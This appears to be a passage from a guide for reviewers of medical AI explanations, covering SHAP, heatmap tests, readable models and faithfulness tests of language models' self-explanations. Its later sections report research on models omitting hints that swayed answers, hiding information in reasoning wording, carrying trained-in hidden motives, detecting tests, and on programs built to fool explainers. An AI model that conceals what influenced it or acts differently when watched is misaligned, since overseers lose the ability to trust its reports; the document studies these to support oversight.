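SHAP comes from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017). It applies a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. SHAP starts from the program's average score and reveals the patient's features one at a time, noting how much the expected score moves at each step. The size of a step can depend on what has already been revealed, so SHAP averages over every possible order. With F for the full set of features, the credit for feature i is

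φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! (|F| − |T| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(T with i) − v(T) ]

The sum runs over every set T of the other features, and v(T) is the expected score when only the features in T are known. The credits always add up to the difference between this patient's score and the average. Lundberg and Lee prove that this is the only way of sharing out the score that has this property and two other reasonable ones. But their theorem takes v as given, and people disagree about what v should be.

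Suppose half the clinic's patients have S = O = 1 and the other half have S = O = 0. Programs A and B both average 0.45, and a patient with an alert scores 0.8, so the credits for scanner and oxygen must add up to 0.35. To compute each credit, we need the expected score for a patient when we know only that the scan was portable.

One answer, the conditional version, is to look only at the patients who had portable scans, which keeps features together as they occur in the data. These patients all had low oxygen, so the expected score is 0.8. The other answer, called the marginal or interventional version, is to set S to 1 and take the oxygen value from any patient, which varies the features separately. In program A, half of these combinations score 0.8 and half score 0.6, so the expected score is 0.7.

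| What is known about the patient | Conditional, A and B | Marginal, A | Marginal, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Portable scan | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| Low oxygen | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.7 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| **Credit to the scanner** | 0.175 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| **Credit to oxygen** | 0.175 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

In the conditional column, whichever feature comes first adds all of the 0.35 and the second adds nothing, so each gets half. In the marginal version, each feature adds the same amount in either order. For a weighted sum like program A, that amount is the feature's weight times its distance from its average, which for the scanner is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25.

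The conditional version uses only the kinds of patient the clinic has. The two programs give the same output for all of these patients, so this version cannot distinguish the programs, however much data the clinic collects. The marginal version runs each program on a patient with a portable scan and normal oxygen, and their outputs differ.

### Which version a reviewer needs

A vendor that says it used SHAP may have used either version. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values using the conditional version, but they simplify the calculation by assuming that features are independent, which turns it into the marginal version.

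Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the conditional and marginal versions each have their uses. They trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, using survey data on 25,535 people. The conditional version gave some of the credit to body mass index, which the model never received, because it is correlated with inputs the model did use. In a second experiment, on loan applications, they reset each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they used the marginal version to rank the features.

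The conditional version did better than the marginal version when Chen and colleagues wanted to learn about the data. In a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, it recovered more of the 40. It can also reveal that a program relies indirectly on a characteristic such as race, through other inputs correlated with it. But a reviewer who wants to know how the program reached its result needs the marginal version. Chen and colleagues say most uses of explanation software need it too.

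Some researchers object that the marginal version runs the program on cases unlike any in its training data. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates this with a plot in which many queried points lie far from the real ones. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) treats it as a serious fault, along with the conditional version's need for a further model of how the features are related. The objection is weaker when the unfamiliar cases could occur in practice. For example, once the portable scanner breaks, the clinic will see patients with low oxygen and a scan from the fixed scanner. The objection is stronger when the method pairs a newborn's age with an adult's weight, because the program's answer is still a fact about the program but will never affect a patient.

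Even the marginal credits are easy to misread. Oxygen's 0.10 in program A does not mean that low oxygen contributed to the alert. If we apply the same method to the alert (1 or 0) instead of the score, the scanner gets 0.5 and oxygen gets nothing. Fixing the scanner would lower the score by 0.5, not by the 0.25 it is credited with. SHAP compares the patient with the average patient, whereas LIME, in the example above, compared the same patient with one who lacked the feature. LIME therefore gave 0.5 and 0.2 for the same run, and both sets of numbers are correct.

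With larger models, the methods often disagree even about which features matter most. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would be perfect agreement). They conclude that no method of this kind is free of assumptions, and that anyone who reports the scores should report the assumptions too. They also note that many of these methods are designed to give the same scores to any two programs whose outputs always match, as those of programs A and C do. Such scores can at best be behaviourally faithful, so a vendor can't use them to support a claim about a program's steps.

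SHAP handles the 85-year-old woman's case better than changing one input at a time, which missed both causes of her alert. When the comparison is a younger patient who had a fixed scan, SHAP attributes half of the alert to her age and half to the scanner.

### Hiding a rule from the explanation

LIME and marginal SHAP explain a program by running it on artificial cases, which the program can treat differently from real ones. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built programs that decided by race or gender alone on real records, but by a harmless feature on records that looked artificial. In tests on data about reoffending, crime rates and credit, LIME ranked the harmless feature first in nearly every case, and SHAP did so in most.

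Those experiments used the then-standard versions of both tools, but Sarpong and Commey still list deliberate manipulation among the known failures of such methods. Feature scores are therefore weak evidence when the vendor has a motive to hide something and the reviewer can only query the product. A reviewer with the source code has a better chance of detecting this, because a slice for the program's result would include the check for artificial records.

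### Heatmaps and where they come from

The simplest heatmap for an image network is the gradient. For each pixel, it gives the rate at which the network's score would change if the pixel's brightness changed slightly. Gradient maps tend to look speckled, and many medical products and papers use Grad-CAM instead. A late layer of an image network holds a set of small grids, each recording where in the image the network found some pattern. Grad-CAM weights every grid by the average gradient of the score with respect to its values, adds the grids together and drops anything negative:

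heatmap = max(0, α₁F₁ + α₂F₂ + …)

Here F₁ is the first grid and α₁ its average gradient. Software then enlarges the result to the size of the image, which can make it look far more precise than it is. In *Confounder-Matched Deep Learning on Cardiac CT*, the map had only sixteen values, enlarged 28-fold. The scans had also been cropped to the heart, which partly accounted for a bright patch near the middle. The researchers therefore called visual plausibility "uninformative".

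A heatmap marks a location but doesn't show what the network responded to there. A bright patch over a tumour could mean that the network responded to the tumour's texture, to a change in the surrounding tissue, or to a mark left by a radiographer. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues, 2022) separates the evidence a method extracts from the interpretation people give it, and treats the interpretation as a hypothesis that needs testing. On this view, the heatmap is only evidence, and "the network recognised the tumour" is a hypothesis about it.

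### Scrambling the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed testing a heatmap method by replacing the network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and making the heatmap again. This removes what the network learned in training, so a heatmap that still looks the same cannot have depended on it.

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced nearly the same picture however many layers the researchers had scrambled. Some other methods still showed the outline of a bird in the test photo after much of the network was random, even though the numbers behind the picture had changed completely. The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a standard tool that traces outlines without a trained network. People had probably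 not noticed the problem because an outline of the bird looks like a sensible explanation of the answer "bird".

In a second test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise their training images. Maps from Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits.

Later work has qualified these results, which are now eight years old. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the outcome also depends on how the weights are randomised. The check still catches failures. In *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle*, scrambling the last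 block of the network changed the predicted disease in between a third and two thirds of the images, yet one method's maps hardly changed, and their correlation with the originals stayed above 0.93.

That study calls passing "a weak guarantee". The conditional Shapley values for the chest clinic, for example, pass because each feature's credit is a quarter of the sum of the two weights, so random weights will nearly always change the numbers. But they give scanner and oxygen equal credit whatever the weights are, and nobody could use them to tell program A from program B. *Automatic Childhood Pneumonia Diagnosis Based on Multi-Model Feature Fusion* goes too far when it treats a pass as showing that its heatmaps are reliable.

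A more demanding test is to plant a known fault and see whether the heatmap reveals it. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network that learned to call an image an automobile when it had a white square in one corner. On images with the square, the brightest point fell inside it 96% of the time for the gradient map and every time for the Grad-CAM map. On images without the square, the figures were 56% and 92%. So heatmaps can expose a shortcut, but the people running this test knew which corner to look at.

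### Recent tests on medical images

Researchers usually test a heatmap's faithfulness by removing the regions it marks as most important and measuring how fast the network's confidence falls. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly. This test is an intervention on the input, and its result depends on what the researchers put in place of the removed regions.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compares two ways of removing image regions to test heatmaps, using a network that classifies breast MRI scans. Each score is the network's average confidence as regions are removed, so lower is better. With the regions painted black, the best heatmap method scored 0.346, barely better than the 0.355 for removing regions at random. With the network blocked from using the regions instead, the best methods scored 0.336 and random removal scored 0.512.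 Real scans don't contain such black patches, so the network probably reacted to the patches as well as to the missing tissue. The network was right on only 57% of its test cases, so the ranking of methods may not carry over to more accurate networks, but the problem with black patches probably will.

In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) tested whether heatmaps that agree better with doctors are also more faithful. They trained one brain tumour classifier normally and another to also keep its heatmaps consistent when the image was flipped or cropped. The brightest point of the second classifier's heatmaps fell inside the radiologists' outline of the tumour in 36% of images, compared with 27% for the first. Of three faithfulness measures, one improved (from 0.73 to 0.78), one got worse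 (from 0.36 to 0.41, where lower is better) and one stayed at 0.57.

For tumours of the pituitary gland, both networks were right more than 94% of the time, but the heatmap's brightest point lay inside the tumour in fewer than 13% of images. These maps may have been accurate, even though a doctor might dismiss them as faulty. Earlier research had found that the type of tumour in this collection can be predicted from parts of the scan outside the tumour, so the networks may have used those parts. Akter and colleagues do not settle whether they did.

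Results are worse for models that give written answers to questions about images. *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) measured how far a model's preference for its answer fell when each of 256 patches of a chest X-ray was hidden, and compared these drops with a heatmap of the model's attention, the internal weights that control how much it draws on each part of the image. The correlation was −0.098 for the medical model MedGemma-4B and −0.117 for the general model Qwen3-VL-8B, which was tested with larger patches. On a second set of X-rays, MedGemma's correlation was 0.061. These results suggest that the heatmaps carried almost no information about which regions mattered.

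A third model, LLaVA-RAD, did better, at 0.137, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time. Its heatmap therefore described how the model processed an image that barely affected its answers.

Sadanandan and Behzadan ran some of the same tests on two ordinary X-ray classifiers to check that the tests could detect a good heatmap. Both classifiers' maps matched the radiologists' outlines better than shuffled maps did. One classifier's maps also passed a test in which the researchers restored the most important regions first, scoring 0.690 against 0.666 for a random order. The difference is statistically clear but small, so the two classifiers' maps are better supported than the others but have not been shown to be complete.

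Building the explainer into the model may help somewhat. *SMILE* (2026) removed everything from CT scans except the regions that an explanation marked as important. Average confidence dropped by 48.1% for SHAP, 36.4% for LIME and 30.2% for the researchers' own built-in explainer. Even the smallest drop was large, and this test can't show whether it happened because the network had also used other regions or because cutting up the scans disrupted its predictions.

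Realistic edits, such as replacing a diseased patch of lung with healthy-looking tissue, would avoid the problem. According to *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026), chest X-rays are so far the only medical images with both the public editing models and the large sets of expert annotations that such tests need.

### Scoring plausibility and fidelity separately

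In January 2026, four researchers at the FDA published a framework for evaluating explanations in medical imaging. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026) presents their own views and is not FDA policy. It proposes a scorecard with four criteria:

| Criterion | What it measures | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether similar images get similar explanations | Add noise, rotate the image or change the radiation dose |
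| Plausibility | Agreement with what experts consider relevant | Compare the heatmap with an outline of the lesion |
| Fidelity | Agreement with how the model reached its output | Scramble the weights, or remove the highlighted region |
| Usefulness | Whether the explanation helps people do the task | Study clinicians working with and without it |

The researchers tried the first three on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of them with a lesion in an exactly known position. They compared two relatives of Grad-CAM. Ablation CAM switches off parts of the network to see how much each contributes to the output, while Eigen CAM extracts the dominant pattern from the network's internal grids. Ablation CAM scored higher on both plausibility and fidelity. The model stayed accurate when the researchers masked the region Eigen CAM had marked as most important, so it can't have depended much on that region.

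Lago and colleagues give an example in which the two scores differ. Suppose a classifier tells sick patients from healthy ones by reading patient information printed in the background of the image. A heatmap that highlights the printing has low plausibility, because no radiologist would look there, but high fidelity, because the classifier used the printing.

Like an explanation in words, a heatmap can match a doctor's view without being faithful to the program, because the doctor's view is about the disease. Once a heatmap has passed tests of fidelity, comparing it with a doctor's view is informative, because a bright patch in the wrong place then suggests a problem with the program. Without those tests, nobody can tell whether a mismatch comes from the program or the heatmap, and a good match may be falsely reassuring.

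For this reason the framework's order of testing is questionable. To save clinicians' time, it tests plausibility before fidelity and sends them only explanations that pass both. The heatmap of the printed text would fail at the second step, plausibility, so clinicians would not see the one explanation that exposed the faulty classifier. For program A, "the portable scanner" would fail the plausibility test and "low oxygen" would pass it. A reviewer can use the scorecard and still test fidelity first.

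The framework sets no passing scores and leaves developers to justify their own for each use. It also acknowledges that scrambling or masking can lower a model's accuracy through effects unrelated to its reasoning, so a fidelity score needs the same caution as the tests above.

### Models that people can read directly

Rudin recommends using programs simple enough to read, which would make post hoc methods unnecessary. A rule list, for example, is a series of conditions that the program checks in order. Program A with the age rule can be written as a rule list: if the patient is over 80, raise an alert; otherwise, if the scan was portable, raise an alert; otherwise do nothing. Rudin's example uses three rules about age, sex and previous offences to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, and it is about as accurate as a widely used commercial product.

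An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results. *Explainable Boosting Machine in Sepsis Prediction Using Platelet Metabolomics* gives the formula for a popular kind:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The left side is the predicted risk on a suitable scale, β₀ is a starting value, fᵢ is the curve for input i, and the last sum covers selected pairs of inputs. Programs A and B are additive models whose curves are straight lines. A plot of the curve for age shows part of the program itself, so there is no need to ask whether it resembles the program. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* notes that developers can also edit a curve that looks wrong.

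Rich Caruana and colleagues described the best-known case for such models in 2015. In the 1990s, researchers had trained several kinds of model to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat those at low risk at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a rule-based model trained on the same data had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk than others. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals had usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A program that relied on this pattern to send them home would have deprived them of the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

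The neural network had presumably learned the same pattern, and nobody could tell what else it had learned, so the researchers chose a simpler, less accurate model. Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model on pneumonia data. In that model, a developer could see the effect of asthma and remove it.

Marginal SHAP values might also have exposed the problem in the neural network by giving asthma a negative value, but only if somebody had examined patients with asthma and trusted the method. With an additive model, a reader who goes through the curves will eventually come to asthma. The case also shows that a faithful explanation can describe bad grounds for a decision. "This patient's risk is low because of asthma" correctly described how the rule-based model reached its result, and it matched the data, but it was a terrible reason to send a patient home.

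Recent comparisons on tabular data find that readable models lose little or no accuracy, though they were once widely thought to lose a lot. These comparisons mostly report the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to one who did not. In *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a readable additive model reached 0.817 two hours into each visit, an opaque model built from many decision trees reached 0.821, and ordinary logistic regression reached 0.742. The gap between the first two is statistically significant, but it means the opaque model ranks only about four more pairs in every thousand correctly. In *Investigating Protective and Risk Factors and Predictive Insights*, a study of perinatal mental health among Aboriginal mothers, the additive model reached 0.821 and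 the best opaque model reached 0.795.

These are single studies, and *Explainability in action* cites a survey in which opaque tree models were among those that most often performed best on healthcare data. A vendor who sells an opaque model for tabular data should at least be able to show how much less accurate a readable one would have been. Readable models are harder to build for scans, because a single pixel means nothing by itself, so a curve showing how its brightness affects the prediction wouldn't explain anything.

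Several readable models can also fit the same data. A developer who trained an additive model on the chest clinic's records could end up with program A, program B or a model with a weight of 0.35 on each fact, because all of them fit equally well. But a reviewer can see which one it is, and question the weight on the scanner before the scanner breaks. This gets harder as the number of curves grows into the hundreds. And if one of the inputs comes from an image network, such as a probability that there is fluid on the lung, the reviewer can see how the model uses that number but not how the network produced it.

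## Judging explanations that an AI model writes about itself

A language model can explain its own output on request. If a hospital product built on such a model flags a patient, a clinician can ask why and get a few fluent sentences, as they might from a colleague. Psychologists have found that people are often wrong about why they made a decision, though we usually assume that they know. Their experiments show what it takes to check such an explanation.

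### People explaining their own choices

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. When asked for reasons, people work out an answer from the situation and from general beliefs about how such decisions are made. In one of their experiments, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everybody denied its influence when the researchers asked.

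Smith and Miller objected in 1978 that such evidence compares what individuals report with an effect measured across a group. The stockings study shows that position influenced some shoppers, but not which ones, so a particular shopper who denied it may have been right.

Later experiments avoided this problem by recording what each person had chosen. Šekrst and Geld describe a 2005 study in which Johansson and colleagues asked people to pick the more attractive of two faces. In some trials, the researchers secretly swapped the faces before asking people to explain their choice. Many participants didn't notice and explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. The researchers found few systematic differences in wording between these explanations and explanations of real choices. They could tell which explanations were false only because they had recorded the choices.

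Some of what people report about their thinking is still useful. Ericsson and Simon distinguished reports of what someone was attending to during a task from explanations of why they reached a result, which need further inference. A radiologist may reliably report that she was looking at the base of the left lung, but be less reliable about why it worried her. Asking for an explanation can also change the thinking. A review of 94 studies found that simply thinking aloud had no detectable average effect on accuracy, while having to describe or explain one's thinking was associated with changes in performance.

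### Adding 36 and 59

The researchers who tested the Texas account of Claude 3.5 Haiku also studied how the model adds. They found that it completed "36+59=" with 95 by using two parallel paths. One estimated the sum, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a number near 92. The other worked out the last digit exactly, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

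They then asked Claude for the sum in one word, and afterwards asked it to explain briefly how it got there. Claude replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens to get 9. The graph for this longer prompt showed the same two paths as before.

The answer is right because both methods are sound ways to add. The rationale is convincing because it describes the method children learn at school. But it is false as an explanation of this run, since it includes a carrying step that the researchers did not find and omits the rough estimate they found. The school method is behaviourally faithful to Claude on every sum Claude gets right, so comparing those answers cannot show that the explanation is false.

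An intervention could test whether Claude carries the 1 when it adds 36 and 59. If someone replaced the last-digit step for 6 and 9 with the step for 1 and 2, the school method would give 83, because there would be nothing to carry. The parallel paths would give 93, the number near 92 that ends in 3. The published experiments include a similar swap in a journal citation, where Claude had to add 36 to a year ending in 9. Putting in the step for 9 and 9 changed its prediction from 1995 to 1998. That confirms the last-digit step but can't rule out carrying, because 9 + 9 also carries a 1. So the case against carrying rests mostly on the graph, which describes a substitute network and captures only part of the calculation.

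Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests why a model's explanation can differ from how it reached its answer. The model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but it had to learn to do the sums without that guidance and developed its own method. If that is right, asking for a longer or more careful explanation will produce a better imitation of a textbook. A model that explains an alert for pneumonia has likewise learned from medical writing how doctors justify such alerts, so it will tend to mention low oxygen whether or not oxygen affected the alert.

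Claude explained the sum after giving the answer, so the explanation could not have contributed to it. A chain of thought, by contrast, comes before the answer, and the model continues from its own text, so the written steps can affect the answer, and sometimes do. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64 in writing, for example, the graph showed it computing the square root of 64. In another test, Claude had to multiply 5 by the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, and the user mentioned having got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the graph showed that it had worked backwards from the user's 4. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Claude's working changed to fit.

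### Planting a hint

Researchers have turned this kind of case into a standard test. Suppose the chest clinic replaces program A with a language model that reads patients' notes. A reviewer gives the model one patient's notes, and it finds no pneumonia. The reviewer then adds the line "a senior consultant believes this is pneumonia" and runs the model again. If the model now finds pneumonia, but its reasoning discusses only the oxygen and the X-ray, the reasoning has left out the line that changed the model's answer.

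Over many questions, the result is a rate:

faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced answers

The best-known figures on whether models disclose what influenced their answers come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. The paper compared models' answers to the same questions with and without a hint, and counted an answer as influenced if it changed to the one the hint suggested. When the hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

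Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test on 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then again with each of six kinds of hint towards a wrong answer. One kind only reordered the options, and Young left it out of the main results. The other five changed 10,276 answers to the suggested one, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size hardly predicted it.

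Young scored the reasoning in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint or just mentioned it. The second accepted any reasoning that contained certain key phrases and sent the rest to a panel of three other models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, judged by key phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
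| "A Stanford professor believes this is the answer" | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| "The automated grader expects this answer" | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer obtained by unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The result in the professor's row depends heavily on the scoring. Nearly every chain of thought mentioned the professor, but only about half counted as relying on the professor's opinion under the stricter standard. A reader of the others would probably have taken the opinion for a passing remark. The scoring also affects which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B comes seventh by one method and first by the other, and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think drops from third to ninth, although Young writes that the relative rankings are stable.

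Faithfulness rates also depend on the design of the hints. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, nearly twice its rate in the Anthropic study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader standard for acknowledging them and possibly an updated model. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) reports that the way a cue reaches the model also affects faithfulness. A vendor who quotes a faithfulness rate should therefore supply the hints and the scoring rules with it. Newer models have replaced many of those in these studies, so the vendor should run the test on the model in the product.

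Clinicians may also see only the final answer, without the reasoning text. In a rougher keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young describes this as suppression, though an answer to a multiple-choice question may leave out the hint because it is short. Whatever the reason, a reviewer needs the reasoning text in the log.

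### What a hint test leaves open

A model that passes has acknowledged one influence that the tester already knew about, but it may be wrong about all the others. At the chest clinic, a reviewer would think to plant a consultant's opinion but is unlikely to plant a note about which scanner took the picture. The model would pass if it wrote "the consultant suspects pneumonia, and the low oxygen supports this", even if the portable scanner had also influenced its diagnosis.

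A vendor could also train the model to mention every opinion it finds in the notes. That model would always pass, even if its reasoning wrongly attributed some answers to an opinion, because the rate covers only influenced answers. A reviewer should also check how often the reasoning attributes unchanged answers to the opinion.

A model's explanations may mention misleading hints reliably but leave out helpful ones. Young cites a study in which Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1. The model's output mentioned 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. Most cues in clinical notes are helpful, and many point to the answer the model would have given anyway. The test ignores those cues because it counts only answers that changed.

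A failure can also mislead, because a chain of thought can be faithful without spelling out the hint, as Young acknowledges, citing work by Zaman and Srivastava. The count is also somewhat noisy because Young ran each question only once without a hint. Answers can vary from run to run, so some that moved to the suggested option might have moved there anyway. Running the unhinted question several times would show how often that happens.

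### Editing the written steps

Another way to test a chain of thought is to change it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when the prompt affects the answer through the written steps, and unfaithful when the prompt affects the answer directly. Unfaithful steps may still look sensible and even predict the answer well without having produced it.

The clinic's language model might work out program A's score in writing: start at 0.1, add 0.5 for the portable scan, add 0.2 for low oxygen, total 0.8, raise an alert. The reviewer could change the 0.5 to 0.1, delete everything after that step and let the model continue. If the model arrives at 0.4 and raises no alert, the result depended on the written number. If it still raises the alert, it may have taken the shortcut or noticed the mistake and corrected it. The new text will often show which, although a model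 can correct a mistake without mentioning it.

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested how much Claude models' answers depended on their written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes and paraphrasing it. The dependence varied greatly between tasks, so a result for one task is weak evidence about another. Roger and Greenblatt showed that a model can hide information in the wording of its reasoning, and paraphrasing tests for this. If the answer stays the same after a paraphrase but changes when the reviewer alters the content, it probably depends on the plain meaning of the steps.

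Whether a model's written reasoning is faithful seems to depend most on the difficulty of the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, and that models can go on writing long after they have settled on an answer. In controlled arithmetic problems, researchers found that models had not yet worked out the answer when they finished reading the question, and computed the intermediate results as they wrote. When a model could answer a question in one word, the steps it writes may contribute nothing to the answer, as would be the case for 36 + 59.

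Tests of this kind usually assess a whole response. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* points out that they don't show what any single step contributed. The answer might depend on the step about the scanner but not on the three sentences about oxygen. To find out, the reviewer has to edit the steps one at a time. Even then, the reviewer can miss a step's contribution if another step is also enough to produce the answer.

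Different tests of the same reasoning can also disagree. Sun (2026) concludes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that no single form of explanation or measure of its quality is enough for all tasks. It makes sense for a reviewer to choose the edit that matches the claim. If the vendor claims that the model's assessment of the X-ray decided the case, the reviewer should change that assessment.

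### Translating internal states into English

A newer method skips the model's own account and translates its internal numbers directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, adapt two copies of a language model. The first, the verbalizer, receives the model's activation, the list of numbers that one layer holds at one point in the text, and writes a short description in English. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the numbers. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals. The score is

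share recovered = 1 − (average squared error ÷ average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average activation scores 0. The versions for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This score doesn't require the text to be readable or true. The researchers made it readable by first training both copies on summaries Claude had written, and then penalising the verbalizer for drifting away from that style. The descriptions therefore began as one model's guesses about another, because the prompt for those summaries asked Claude to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage.

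These descriptions have already been useful. In one test, the user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to run code to calculate a sum whose answer is 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on its own result, and a graph of the model's features supported this. In a second experiment, auditors had to find the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors who had the descriptions but not the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors who had other tools.

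The developers also tested the descriptions by changing them. One description, from the end of the first line of a rhyming couplet, suggested that Claude was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They edited "rabbit" to "mouse" (and changed related words to match), rebuilt the activation from both versions and added the difference to Claude's own activation. About half the time, Claude then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house". To look for a private code between the two copies, they paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French, and the reconstruction score fell only slightly. Deleting individual true claims about the input text hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to verify any one claim.

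Many of the claims are false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for the Opus 4.6 version, 64% of claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that further training did not reduce the rate of false claims. They advise reading the descriptions for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur across several words, and confirming findings by other methods. They also warn that the verbalizer, because it is a full language model, may infer things the activation doesn't contain, and that it can't show which algorithm the model is running.

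### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld object to the score itself. The reconstructor can rebuild an activation from any description that identifies it, even if the description is wrong about what the activation does.

In Program A, for example, the two internal values for an ill patient are 0.5 and 0.2. Suppose a verbalizer wrote "a patient with a portable scan and low oxygen, whose low oxygen is about to set off the alert". Anyone who knows the program's weights can rebuild both values from the first half of this description. The second half is false, but neither deleting it nor replacing it with the truth about the scanner would improve the score.

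With real descriptions, changing a clause usually changes the reconstruction a little. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but reply that the clause then gets credit for moving the numbers in the right direction, which a suitably worded false clause can also do. They compare this to a police lineup, where a witness who doesn't know what a suspect did that night may still describe him well enough for the police to pick him out.

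An experiment supports them and goes somewhat further. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* trained two versions for Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from ordinary summaries and the other from summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with falsehoods about the text. After training, the second version recovered 0.68 of the variation, compared with 0.70 for the first, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Training also reduced the ordinary version's share of plausible claims from 21% to 7.6%. So the score did not guarantee that the text, read as plain English, even identified the passage correctly. This may be partly because the descriptions quote the last word of the passage. A version trained to write only the paragraph about that word still scored 0.67. These results come from a small model and a small dataset and may not hold for Claude, whose descriptions were more often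 right but scored lower, at 0.61.

This objection doesn't apply to the rabbit experiment, in which the researchers changed the model's state and observed what it wrote. Nor does it apply to a similar experiment in which Claude's instructions offered a reward for even numbers but a user asked for an odd one. When the researchers edited "rewarded" to "penalized" in Claude's state, it gave an odd number more often. Šekrst and Geld agree that these results show that the state affects the output, but deny that they establish what the state is. It could be a belief about rewards, as the developers think, a representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards certain numbers, since each would respond to the edit in the same way.

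The same gap matters more for claims that nobody can check directly. The descriptions suggested that Claude suspected a test on 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations that users had agreed to share. When the researchers made test prompts more realistic, the figure tended to drop. Some internal state evidently differs between tests and real use, but these comparisons don't show whether it is a suspicion of being tested or only registers that the prompt has the format of a benchmark. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the figures as relative, and don't take 26% to mean that Claude believed it was in a test that often.

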